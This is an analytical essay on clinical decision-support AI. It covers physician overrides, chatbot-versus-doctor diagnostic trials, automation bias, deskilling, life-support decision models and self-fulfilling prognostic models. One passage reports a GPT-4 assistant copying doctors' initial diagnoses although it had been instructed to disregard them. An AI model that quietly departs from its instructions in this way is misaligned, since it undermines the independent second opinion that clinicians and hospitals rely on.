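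Unsafe advice would be much rarer in a system fit for use. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians overriding advice at the same rates would reject about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones, so 97% of their overrides would be of safe advice. Some of those rejections would still improve treatment, because a safe dose is not always the best one.

Studies of other software also show that overrides are often mistaken. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of automatic drug warnings. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and all five studies that examined harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used images with known diagnoses, and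 clinicians who rejected the software's suggestion were right in 33 of 104 cases.

This complicates a proposal to train clinical software on overrides. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work at the company Altitude, treat each override as a comparison in which a clinician prefers one treatment to another. They distinguish five reasons for an override: the clinician may know something that is not in the record, disagree about the right treatment, lack time or staff, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. Only disagreement about the right treatment should directly change the software's estimate of which treatment is better.

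Their example is a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend. If 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians override the recommendation because they have never started the drug themselves, software that counts votes will stop recommending a good treatment. Singh and colleagues therefore give each clinician a capability score, κ, from 0 to 1, and model the probability that the clinician prefers treatment a to the recommendation r as

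P(a preferred to r) = σ((β₀ + β₁κ) × [R(a) − R(r)])

R is the estimated value of a treatment for that patient, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In training, each choice has the weight β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's capability. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1 (invented values), an override by a clinician with a capability of 0.2 has a weight of 0.3, and an acceptance by one with a capability of 0.9 has a weight of 1. The 35 overrides then total 10.5 and the 15 acceptances total 15, so the software keeps recommending the drug.

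The weakness is that the software scores clinicians' capability by how well their choices fit its current estimate of the best treatment, so those who rightly disagree with it may look incapable. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. But this check brings back confounding, because patients whose doctors override the advice may be sicker than the rest. The software also can't learn from overrides of a treatment it no longer recommends, and it may learn clinicians' biases against some groups of patients. Singh and colleagues designed the method for long-term care, where clinicians see the same patients repeatedly, and have not yet published results.

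Clinicians may also fail to override advice that is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI's classification of fictitious patients. In their experiment with 228 physicians, warnings against good treatments led physicians to avoid those treatments. Training software on those choices would reinforce its mistaken warnings.

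Physicians' changes to a recommendation have a similar problem. Singh and colleagues consider them the most informative response, because they show both that the advice was nearly right and how to improve it. But if physicians tend to move their plans partway toward any advice, a small change may only show how strongly the software influenced them. Developers could measure this influence by asking physicians for their plans before showing them the recommendation, as Festor and colleagues did in their simulation.

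## Chatbots alone against doctors with chatbots: the case for removing the clinician

In the sepsis experiment, the model chose worse treatments than physicians did without it, so departing from its advice often helped. When the software is better than the doctor, departing from its advice is more likely to be a mistake. The best evidence that doctors can make a good answer worse comes from experiments with chatbots built on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. These chatbots rely on what people have written about similar cases, whereas the oxygen model calculates a treatment effect from patient records.

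### Three experiments with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% CI −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points more than the physicians without it (95% CI 2 to 30).

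GPT-4 could have given the physicians who used it better answers than their own, but they mostly failed to get those answers or use them. One possible reason is that the researchers had refined their instructions to the chatbot over several attempts, while the physicians typed whatever occurred to them.

The 92% is a score on a points scheme, not a rate of correct diagnoses. According to a later trial that used the same scheme, it has 19 points, and only four are for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 are for plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them, which a chatbot can write out quickly and completely.

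The group's second trial concerned management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five cases in stages, so they had to commit to a plan before learning more. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7% (adjusted difference 6.5 points, 95% CI 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, a similar lead over the unaided physicians, but that difference was not statistically significant (7.3 points, 95% CI −0.7 to 15.4). The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving doctors a chatbot than for replacing them with one.

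Graders gave points for reasonable answers and took none away for wrong ones, which favors long answers. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of having GPT-4 to 3.7 points (95% CI 0.7 to 6.7). A reviewer who did not know which physicians had used the chatbot judged that 7.7% of answers from physicians who had used it could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from those who had not. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, cautions that the contrast between the two trials could come from the tasks, the scoring or the way physicians used the chatbot.

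Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a doctor. The doctor and the chatbot each analyzed the case, and the chatbot then compared and criticized both analyses. Of the 70 clinicians, one group saw the chatbot's analysis before writing their own, and the other group wrote theirs first.

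| Average score | Doctor alone | Doctor with chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 2026 | 75% | 85% (chatbot first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |

A better design removed most of the 2024 loss, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But adding a doctor did not improve on the chatbot's own score in any of the three trials. The 2026 gain may also be somewhat inflated. The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's first answers, so their improvement includes any benefit of looking at a case twice.

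The order of opinions mattered most for the final diagnosis and next steps, where clinicians who saw the chatbot's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). One likely reason is that the chatbot copied the doctors, although it had been instructed to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the chatbot did. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the chatbot until the chatbot has given its own.

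Experiments outside medicine support the same conclusion. According to epocrates' summary, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better.

### Microsoft's comparison with newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 more typical emergency cases from a Boston database related to MIMIC, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

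The physicians could consult reference works, which removes one objection to the test of the system's 2025 version. That version, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), was about four times as accurate as physicians, but those physicians had worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to Medical Economics.

Most of the Microsoft system's accuracy comes from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases by itself. This is notable because the software starts with only a brief description and must request all other information. An earlier study of 21 language models, covered in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), found that they were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the early reasoning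 that leads to one.

The hard cases exaggerate the gap, since hospitals would normally refer such patients to specialists or teams, and the comparison included neither. The emergency cases are a fairer test, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* lists several limits. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The simulator could make up findings that were requested but missing from the record. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. These faults affect both doctors and software, and would have to affect one much more than the other to explain a gap of 33 points.

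The study did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to have consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston use the system alongside their normal care and to compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

The usual argument for having a doctor check software that is right 80% of the time is that the doctor will catch the errors in the other 20%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested this with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

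About 70% of physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The newsletter AI-Rx reports mean scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The raw difference is 11.6 points, but the newsletter gives it as 14, presumably after statistical adjustment. If the scores cover all six cases, the raw loss was about 23 points in the three cases with flawed advice.

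AI-Rx attributes the whole loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had the chatbot. Some of the difference arose because the first group got help that the second did not. Only a group without AI could show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than they would have been on their own. The trial also had no untrained physicians, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

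In a small British study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Among the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary screening. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

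People may not notice when AI makes them less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. The students had little clinical experience, but physicians in the sepsis experiment also showed no clear sign of rejecting poor recommendations. Explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased diagnostic model.

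Sánchez suggests that AI assistance works where doctors can easily check its output. A radiologist can look again at a spot that the software has marked, and in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. A doctor checking a diagnosis of a complicated illness has to redo most of the reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, assistance may work less well for treatment-effect estimates, which are especially hard to check because no scan or examination shows that a drug will lower a patient's risk by 10 points.

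Automation bias by itself is no reason to prefer software to doctors. A doctor who accepts every recommendation gets the same results as the software alone, so the doctor's review adds nothing but does no harm. If the software is worse than the doctor, the remedy is to remove the software.

### Loss of skill

A useful check also needs a doctor who could do the work without help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so different patients or the time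 of year could explain part of the decline.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
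|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is the better-designed study, because it was planned in advance and followed the same doctors through all three phases. But it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% CI 0.76 to 1.12), and the lower limit would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

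The risk of losing skill may be greater for treatment decisions, since a doctor who accepts a recommended dose every few hours gets little practice at choosing one. But this is also an argument against removing the doctor, because a hospital whose doctors never choose doses would have nobody to take over when the software fails.

### The override argument

The case for removing the clinician rests on two premises:

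1. The software is right more often than the doctor.
2. When they disagree, the doctor cannot tell which of them is right.

If both hold, overrides lower accuracy on average. Let p be the share of patients for whom the software is right and q the share for whom the doctor is. Patients for whom both are right count equally toward p and q, so

p − q = (only the software right) − (only the doctor right)

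When p is larger than q, the software must therefore be right in more of the disagreements than the doctor is. A doctor who cannot tell when the software is right overrides a typical mix of its right and wrong answers, and so replaces more right answers than wrong ones.

For example, the software might be right for 80 of 100 patients and the doctor for 70.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both right | 56 |
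| Only the software right | 24 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 |
| Both wrong | 6 |

If the doctor never overrides the software, 80 patients get the right answer. If the doctor overrides it in a random half of the 38 disagreements, 12 patients lose a right answer and 7 gain one, which leaves 75. If the doctor overrides it in every disagreement, 70 patients get the right answer, the same number as when the doctor decides alone.

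Microsoft's figures for emergency cases make the argument much stronger. If the doctors' errors were unrelated to the software's, only the software would be right for about 43 patients in 100, and only the doctor for about 9. If the same cases are hard for both, the number for whom only the doctor is right would be even smaller.

The second premise fails when the doctor has information that the software lacks. Suppose that in 10 of the 38 disagreements, the patient's family has just mentioned a dangerous earlier reaction to the drug that is not in the record, and that the doctor is right in 9 of those 10. A doctor who overrides the software only for these patients corrects 9 errors and introduces 1, so 88 patients get the right answer, compared with 80 for the software alone and 70 for the doctor alone. The first premise is still true, because the software alone is right more often than the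 doctor alone, but the doctor can now pick out some of the software's errors.

In general, overrides help when the doctor is right more often than the software in the cases where the doctor overrides it. Average accuracy over all patients doesn't show whether this is true, and a doctor's confidence doesn't either, since a doctor who feels equally sure in all 38 disagreements is back at 70.

At the bedside, a doctor can notice that a patient looks worse than expected from the numbers. The trials with written cases could hardly show this advantage, because doctor and chatbot read the same text. Goh and colleagues warn that clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts in their diagnostic trial, and that the results do not support using a chatbot without a physician's oversight.

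A chatbot can accept such facts in plain words, whereas the AI Clinician could use only its 48 variables. If the doctor types in the earlier drug reaction and the chatbot changes its answer for the same 9 patients, accuracy rises without any override. The doctor is still essential here, but as a source of information. The doctor also needs the final say only if there are facts that the doctor cannot put into words, or that the software misjudges even when given them.

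### From diagnoses to treatment effects

A diagnosis can usually be checked against a biopsy, a culture or the later course of the illness, so researchers can count the patients in each row of the table above. They cannot fill in the table for treatments, because each patient's outcome under the other treatment remains unknown.

The management trial avoided this problem by having five experts agree on a scoring rubric for each case. Its scores therefore measure how fully an answer covers what experts consider reasonable. As in the sepsis experiment, a treatment that works better than experts believe would get no credit. Some management questions also have no single right answer. Goh and colleagues consider four options reasonable for a hospital patient with a 2 cm lung nodule: an immediate biopsy, a later biopsy, a scan or monitoring alone. The choice depends on the patient's wishes, life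 expectancy and chance of returning for follow-up. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* notes that there is far less research on how to evaluate management decisions than on how to evaluate diagnoses.

Diagnostic skill is also weak evidence of skill at estimating treatment effects, so the first premise is much less secure for treatment effects than for diagnoses. Doctors have described pneumonia and heart failure in many texts, and a chatbot can learn to recognize them from those descriptions. But nobody knows which patients with septic shock will live longer if they get vasopressin early, so a chatbot can't learn this from texts. Researchers might find out by training a model on patient records, but confounding could bias its estimates, and the AI Clinician and the vasopressin model have not been shown to choose better than doctors.

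The second premise is probably more secure. Doctors sometimes learn that a diagnosis was wrong, but a single patient's outcome cannot show that an estimate of a drug's effect was wrong, so they have little chance to learn when to distrust such estimates. Knowing facts that are missing from the record helps them correct the description of the patient, but not necessarily the estimate of the drug's effect.

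A trial could test both premises for treatments by randomizing only the patients for whom doctor and software disagree, half to the doctor's choice and half to the software's. The other patients would get the same treatment either way. If mortality were 30% with the doctors' choices and 27% with the software's, the trial would need about 7,100 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctor and software disagreed about one patient in three, it would have to screen about 21,000. Microsoft needed only 325 emergency cases to show a large gap in diagnosis, because each case had an answer to compare with.

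Before randomization, each doctor could also write down any fact that led them to disagree with the software and that the software did not have. If the second premise fails in the way described above, patients with such a note should die less often under the doctors' choices than under the software's, even if the software does better for the other patients. The hospital could then follow the software by default and let doctors override it when they give a reason.

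## Life support: decisions that depend on the patient's values

When doctors and families decide whether to keep a patient on a ventilator, the right answer can differ between two patients with the same illness and prospects if only one of them would accept life with a severe disability. This complicates the override argument, which relies on counting right and wrong answers. Life-support decisions are common. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

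### A model of what colleagues would decide

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built a decision-support system for this choice from intensive-care doctors' judgments. The method (BAIT) comes from economics, where researchers use people's choices to infer how much each feature of an option matters to them.

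Doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals first listed the criteria they thought they used. After a pilot, the team invited 75 specialists and trainees, and 36 of them each judged 25 invented patients. For each patient, the doctor chose to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. A statistical model estimated how strongly each criterion shifted their choices toward or away from withdrawal. Levels are numbered from 0, and each step up adds the weight shown.

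| Criterion | Levels | Weight, continue | Weight, one-week trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further stay in intensive care | Weeks; months | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Course of illness | Worsening; not improving | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| Age | 40; 55; 70; 85 | −1.85 | −0.97 |
| Frailty score at admission | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6 | −1.08 | −0.32 |
| Life expectancy before admission | 6–12 months; 1–5 years; over 5 years | 0.49 | 0.34 |
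| Suffering | Limited; severe | −1.14 | −0.39 |
| Expected heart impairment | Four grades | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Expected lung impairment | Three grades | −1.33 | −0.40 |
| Expected kidney impairment | Three grades | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Expected neurological impairment | Three grades | −0.70 | −0.26 |
| Tube feeding | No; yes | −0.78 | −0.38 |
| Patient's or family's view of expected physical disability | Possibly acceptable; most likely unacceptable | −3.28 | −1.94 |

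The weights add up to a score C for continuing, which starts at 7.28, and a score T for the trial period, which starts at 3.55. Withdrawal has a score of 0. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is

e^C / (e^C + e^T + 1)

One example is a 70-year-old with a frailty score of 3–4 and a prior life expectancy of 1–5 years, who is not improving but suffers little. The doctors expect a few more weeks in intensive care, then second-grade heart, lung and neurological impairment, with no kidney impairment or tube feeding. If the disability is possibly acceptable to the patient, the model predicts that 50% of doctors would continue life support, 37% would try another week and 13% would withdraw it. If the disability is most likely unacceptable, the figures become 9%, 26% and 64%. In the model, this change counts against continuing about as much as adding 27 years to the patient's age.

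The model scored 0.25 on McFadden's ρ², a measure of fit. Thoral and colleagues call this good, but it leaves individual decisions hard to predict. Their figures imply that the model gave the option a doctor actually chose a typical probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The team had fitted the model to these same choices.

A doctor who uses the system enters the twelve criteria and sees the percentage of colleagues expected to make each choice. Colors show which criteria favor continuing life support and which favor withdrawing it. The percentages predict what doctors would decide. They are not based on patients' outcomes and cannot show that a popular choice is right. If the 36 doctors were all too pessimistic about frail patients, the system would reproduce their pessimism.

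The model includes patients' values only as one item with two levels, and doctors' choices determine its weight. The pilot also had a middle level for patients who would accept some limitations but not others, according to Thoral and colleagues' supplement. Without that level, a patient who could live with a wheelchair but not with breathlessness cannot be entered accurately. The cases also named no disease and described a single moment, whereas doctors reassess real patients repeatedly.

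Thoral and colleagues worry that the system may reinforce majority opinion, which is partly why they show percentages instead of advice. A doctor who sees that only 9% of colleagues would continue may still take that as advice. The system is safer as a way to start a discussion, for example about why trainees gave frailty more weight than specialists. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology, so an independent evaluation would be especially useful.

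### Why a survival estimate cannot settle the choice

A model of treatment effects would supply what BAIT lacks, but it would not be enough either. Suppose that a treatment raises survival from 20% to 30%, and that six in ten of the additional survivors have a severe disability. Count death as 0 and a good recovery as 1, and let v be the value a patient puts on surviving with that disability. The gain from treatment is

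0.10 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × v) = 0.04 + 0.06v

| Value of survival with severe disability | Gain from treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 (as good as full recovery) | 0.10 |
| 0 (no better than death) | 0.04 |
| −0.8 (much worse than death) | −0.008 |

The first two patients should have the treatment and the third should not, although the estimate is the same for all three. The choice changes at a value of about −0.67.

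A more precise mortality estimate would not help the third patient decide. If the treatment saved 5 patients in 100 instead of 10, the loss would be smaller, and if it saved 15, the loss would be larger. The share of survivors with a severe disability matters much more. If it were five in ten, the same patient would gain 0.01. The AI Clinician, the oxygen model and the vasopressin model could not provide that share. The sum also leaves out the burden of treatment. A patient who counts weeks on a ventilator as a loss of 0.05 would refuse even if they gave life with a severe disability a value of 0.

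Some doctors call treatment futile when its chance of success falls below a threshold, such as 1%. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that a better prediction can show which side of the threshold a patient is on, but that choosing the threshold is a value judgment. *Medical futility and its challenges* notes that for many patients and families, a 1% chance is much better than none.

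### Predictions that confirm themselves

A patient's predicted risk of death does not usually show how much a treatment would help. Life support can be an exception, because if a patient would certainly die without a ventilator, the chance of surviving with it is the treatment effect. But that chance must be estimated as if treatment continues, and hospital records cannot show whether patients whose doctors stopped life support would have survived if they had continued it.

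In a hypothetical example, 100 patients in a coma have the same brain-scan result, and 20 of them would recover with enough time. Doctors can't tell which 20. They withdraw treatment from 80 patients because they expect poor outcomes, and 4 of the other 20 recover. A model trained on all 100 records therefore predicts a 4% chance of recovery. If the hospital then withdraws treatment whenever the predicted chance is below 5%, no patient with that scan result recovers. A model trained on the new records predicts a 0% chance, and its predictions match the outcomes because the hospital withdraws treatment from all of these patients.

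*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its example, a model predicts 9% survival for a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, below the hospital's 10% cutoff. Such patients no longer get the machine, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%, so later improvements in the machine would go unnoticed.

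Checking a model's accuracy after its introduction may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its dying cancer patients, but now reserves it for those with the best predicted survival. If half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones, the hospital now treats only the slow-growing half, even though fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation.

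| Alive after six months | Slow-growing | Fast-growing |
|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70% | 40% |
| After: only slow-growing tumors treated | 70% | 20% |

Ten more patients in every 100 now die within six months. Yet the model's score for distinguishing survivors from non-survivors rises from 0.65 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, because survival now differs more between the two groups of patients.

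Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a past practice of treating everyone or no one. If treatment harms neither group, reserving it for the group with the better forecast never lowers this score. But when a model directs effective treatment to high-risk patients, the treatment prevents deaths the model predicted, so the model looks less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted risks match the actual death rates both before and after its introduction, the model has changed nobody's outcome.

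Real records may contain many such hidden errors. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 experts reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who had died at one US center after being resuscitated. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and the other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued.

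For 913 patients (64%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. All the experts who reviewed the case agreed on this for only 227 patients (16%), so they disagreed in most of the 913 cases. For 203 patients, at least one expert put the chance at 10% or more. These estimates are opinions, and the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Even so, a model trained on these records would treat all 1,431 deaths as evidence that such patients cannot recover.

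Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. But doctors withdraw treatment mostly from patients who seem worst off, and Elmer and colleagues warn that leaving those patients out makes the remaining group unrepresentative. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, and trials that randomize whole hospitals or units to use a model or not. Predicting the outcome under continued treatment still requires records of similar patients whose treatment continued. If every doctor withdraws treatment from a certain kind of patient, no calculation can determine how those patients would have fared had it continued.

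### Values as inputs

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), McDougall objected to software that ranks treatments by values built into it. McDougall's example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how well they prolonged life, although some patients would accept a shorter life for more comfort. McDougall was concerned that patients who join the discussion after the software has ranked the options can only react to priorities that are not theirs, and that they and their doctors may not notice that the ranking reflects any priorities. McDougall wanted "value-flexible" software, in which the patient's priorities determine the ranking from the start.

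Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that machine learning can take patients' values into account, probably better than overworked cancer doctors do. Di Nucci added that the problem is not new, because doctors also rank options before asking patients what they want, and that Watson only recommends treatments, which leaves the decision to doctor and patient. McDougall answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that such systems create opportunities as well as risks. Both agree that values can be inputs, so they disagree mostly about how much harm a ranking does when it leaves them out.

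Di Nucci's weakest point is the reply that software only advises. Recommendations swayed physicians in the sepsis experiment, and a ranking based on the wrong values could sway them too.

Di Nucci also worries that mixing patients' values into the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. Software can avoid this by first showing its estimates of survival and disability, then separately showing the effect of the patient's values, as in the formula above. *Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model* (2023) describes a prototype with sliders that change the balance between clinical factors and the patient's values. The prototype uses a fixed list of values concerning the patient's occupation, so it would need a very different list for decisions about life support.

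Researchers can test whether such software helps. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose measuring value-congruence, a standard borrowed from research on decision aids for patients. A trial could record patients' priorities, randomly assign the patients to decide with or without the software, and compare how often each group's choices fit their priorities.

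### Someone who can answer for the decision

Another argument for human control is that someone must be answerable when treatment stops and a patient dies. Prince and colleagues would let software inform these decisions but insist that doctors or courts keep final responsibility. An answerable person can reconsider the decision when a relative mentions something new. That person does not have to be the treating doctor. Prince and colleagues note that doctors in Texas may withdraw treatment they judge futile after consulting an ethics committee, while in Canada the final authority lies with the patient's substitute decision-maker or an independent board.

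The objection is that a person can be held responsible for a decision without having any control over it. A doctor might have five minutes to confirm a recommendation to withdraw treatment, be unable to see what it is based on, and need a committee's permission to reject it. If the recommendation is wrong, the hospital and the manufacturer can blame the doctor who signed it, but the patient is no safer than if the software had acted alone.

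This is a strong objection to nominal oversight, but not to requiring that someone be answerable. Whoever is legally liable, the person answerable for the decision needs enough time, access to the reasons for the advice, and the authority to continue treatment. A useful test is whether the doctor could justify the decision to the family without mentioning the software. "Most of my colleagues would stop" fails that test because it gives no reason that concerns this patient. BAIT can't supply such a reason because, as Thoral and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain why doctors consider its criteria relevant.

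### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Many intensive-care patients cannot express their wishes, and most have left no written instructions, so someone else has to judge what they would have wanted. Prince and colleagues cite research in which relatives and other substitute decision-makers misjudged patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases. They also cite a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences over time, so even written instructions can be out of date.

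Clinicians may misjudge patients' wishes about life support too, although the evidence is indirect. Thoral and colleagues report that in similar experiments the general public was more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw life support. *Medical futility and its challenges* reports that critically ill patients are more likely than healthy people, including doctors and nurses, to choose treatments with little chance of success. Doctors therefore cannot correct for their own preferences by always favoring more treatment or always favoring less.

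One proposal is to use an algorithm to predict the patient's preference. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with formalizing this idea in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical medical situations and using traits such as age, religion and education to estimate what a similar patient would choose. The main objection is that even an accurate estimate rests on what other people want. A patient may share the traits of a group that mostly refuses ventilation but have disagreed with that choice for years.

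Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the idea, arguing that relatives often misjudge what the patient would want and find these decisions very stressful. Marchegiani replies in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that if the patient's writings show what they would have wanted, people can read those passages directly. If they do not, Marchegiani argues, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's text but still sounds like the patient, which could easily mislead a grieving family.

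Marchegiani would use software only to find and quote the patient's relevant statements, with their dates and context. The family and doctors could then see whether a remark about "never living like that" came from a serious conversation or a joke about a film. This is the better starting point because the family can check what the software found.

But the dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the record contains dozens of weak and conflicting clues. Someone still has to weigh them, and a model might do this better than an exhausted relative. Prince and colleagues describe the personalized predictor as hypothetical and note that research has yet to compare its accuracy with that of relatives. *Patient preference predictors revisited* points out that in neurological intensive care, a predictor would also have to work within the short time available for a decision.

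A fair comparison would ask people about their wishes while they can still answer, then test how well relatives, doctors and software predict those answers. Even the most accurate predictor would need stronger evidence to predict that a patient would want to stop life support than to predict that they would want to continue. A patient wrongly kept on life support may suffer through unwanted treatment, but the family and doctors can still stop it, whereas nobody can correct or even discover the mistake if life support is withdrawn against the patient's wishes.

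## Software that acts without approval: ventilators, Utah prescriptions and the legal limits

Some ventilators change their own settings without anyone's approval. Most such changes can easily be reversed within minutes, unlike a decision to withdraw life support. Utah is testing software that may eventually issue prescriptions without approval too. Both are examples of software with the highest degree of authority, where clinicians set limits beforehand or check results afterwards.

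### A ventilator that adjusts itself

A closed-loop system takes a measurement, compares it with a target, adjusts the treatment and measures again. The ventilator mode INTELLiVENT-ASV does this with SpO2 and the carbon dioxide in the air a patient breathes out, which shows whether the patient is getting enough air. If SpO2 falls below the target range, the ventilator adds oxygen or raises the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. If carbon dioxide climbs too high, the ventilator delivers more air per minute.

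Clinicians choose the targets, usually by picking a preset, and can override them at any time. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* lists SpO2 targets of 92–96% for most patients, 88–94% for those with severe lung injury and 95–99% after brain injury. The ventilator can hold a patient at 93%, but it cannot determine whether 97% would give that patient a better chance of survival. The closed loop leaves that question to the clinician, and the oxygen model tries to answer it.

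Such a system does not need machine learning. This one sets the rate and depth of breaths using formulas from respiratory physiology. Part of every breath only fills the windpipe and other airways, where the blood takes up no oxygen. If that part is 150 mL, then 10 breaths of 600 mL a minute and 30 breaths of 300 mL a minute both deliver 4.5 liters of useful air, but the faster pattern moves 9 liters in total instead of 6. Deeper breaths waste less air but stretch the lungs more. The formulas find the combination of rate and depth that takes the least work. Engineers did not derive them from records of doctors' choices, so confounding cannot distort them.

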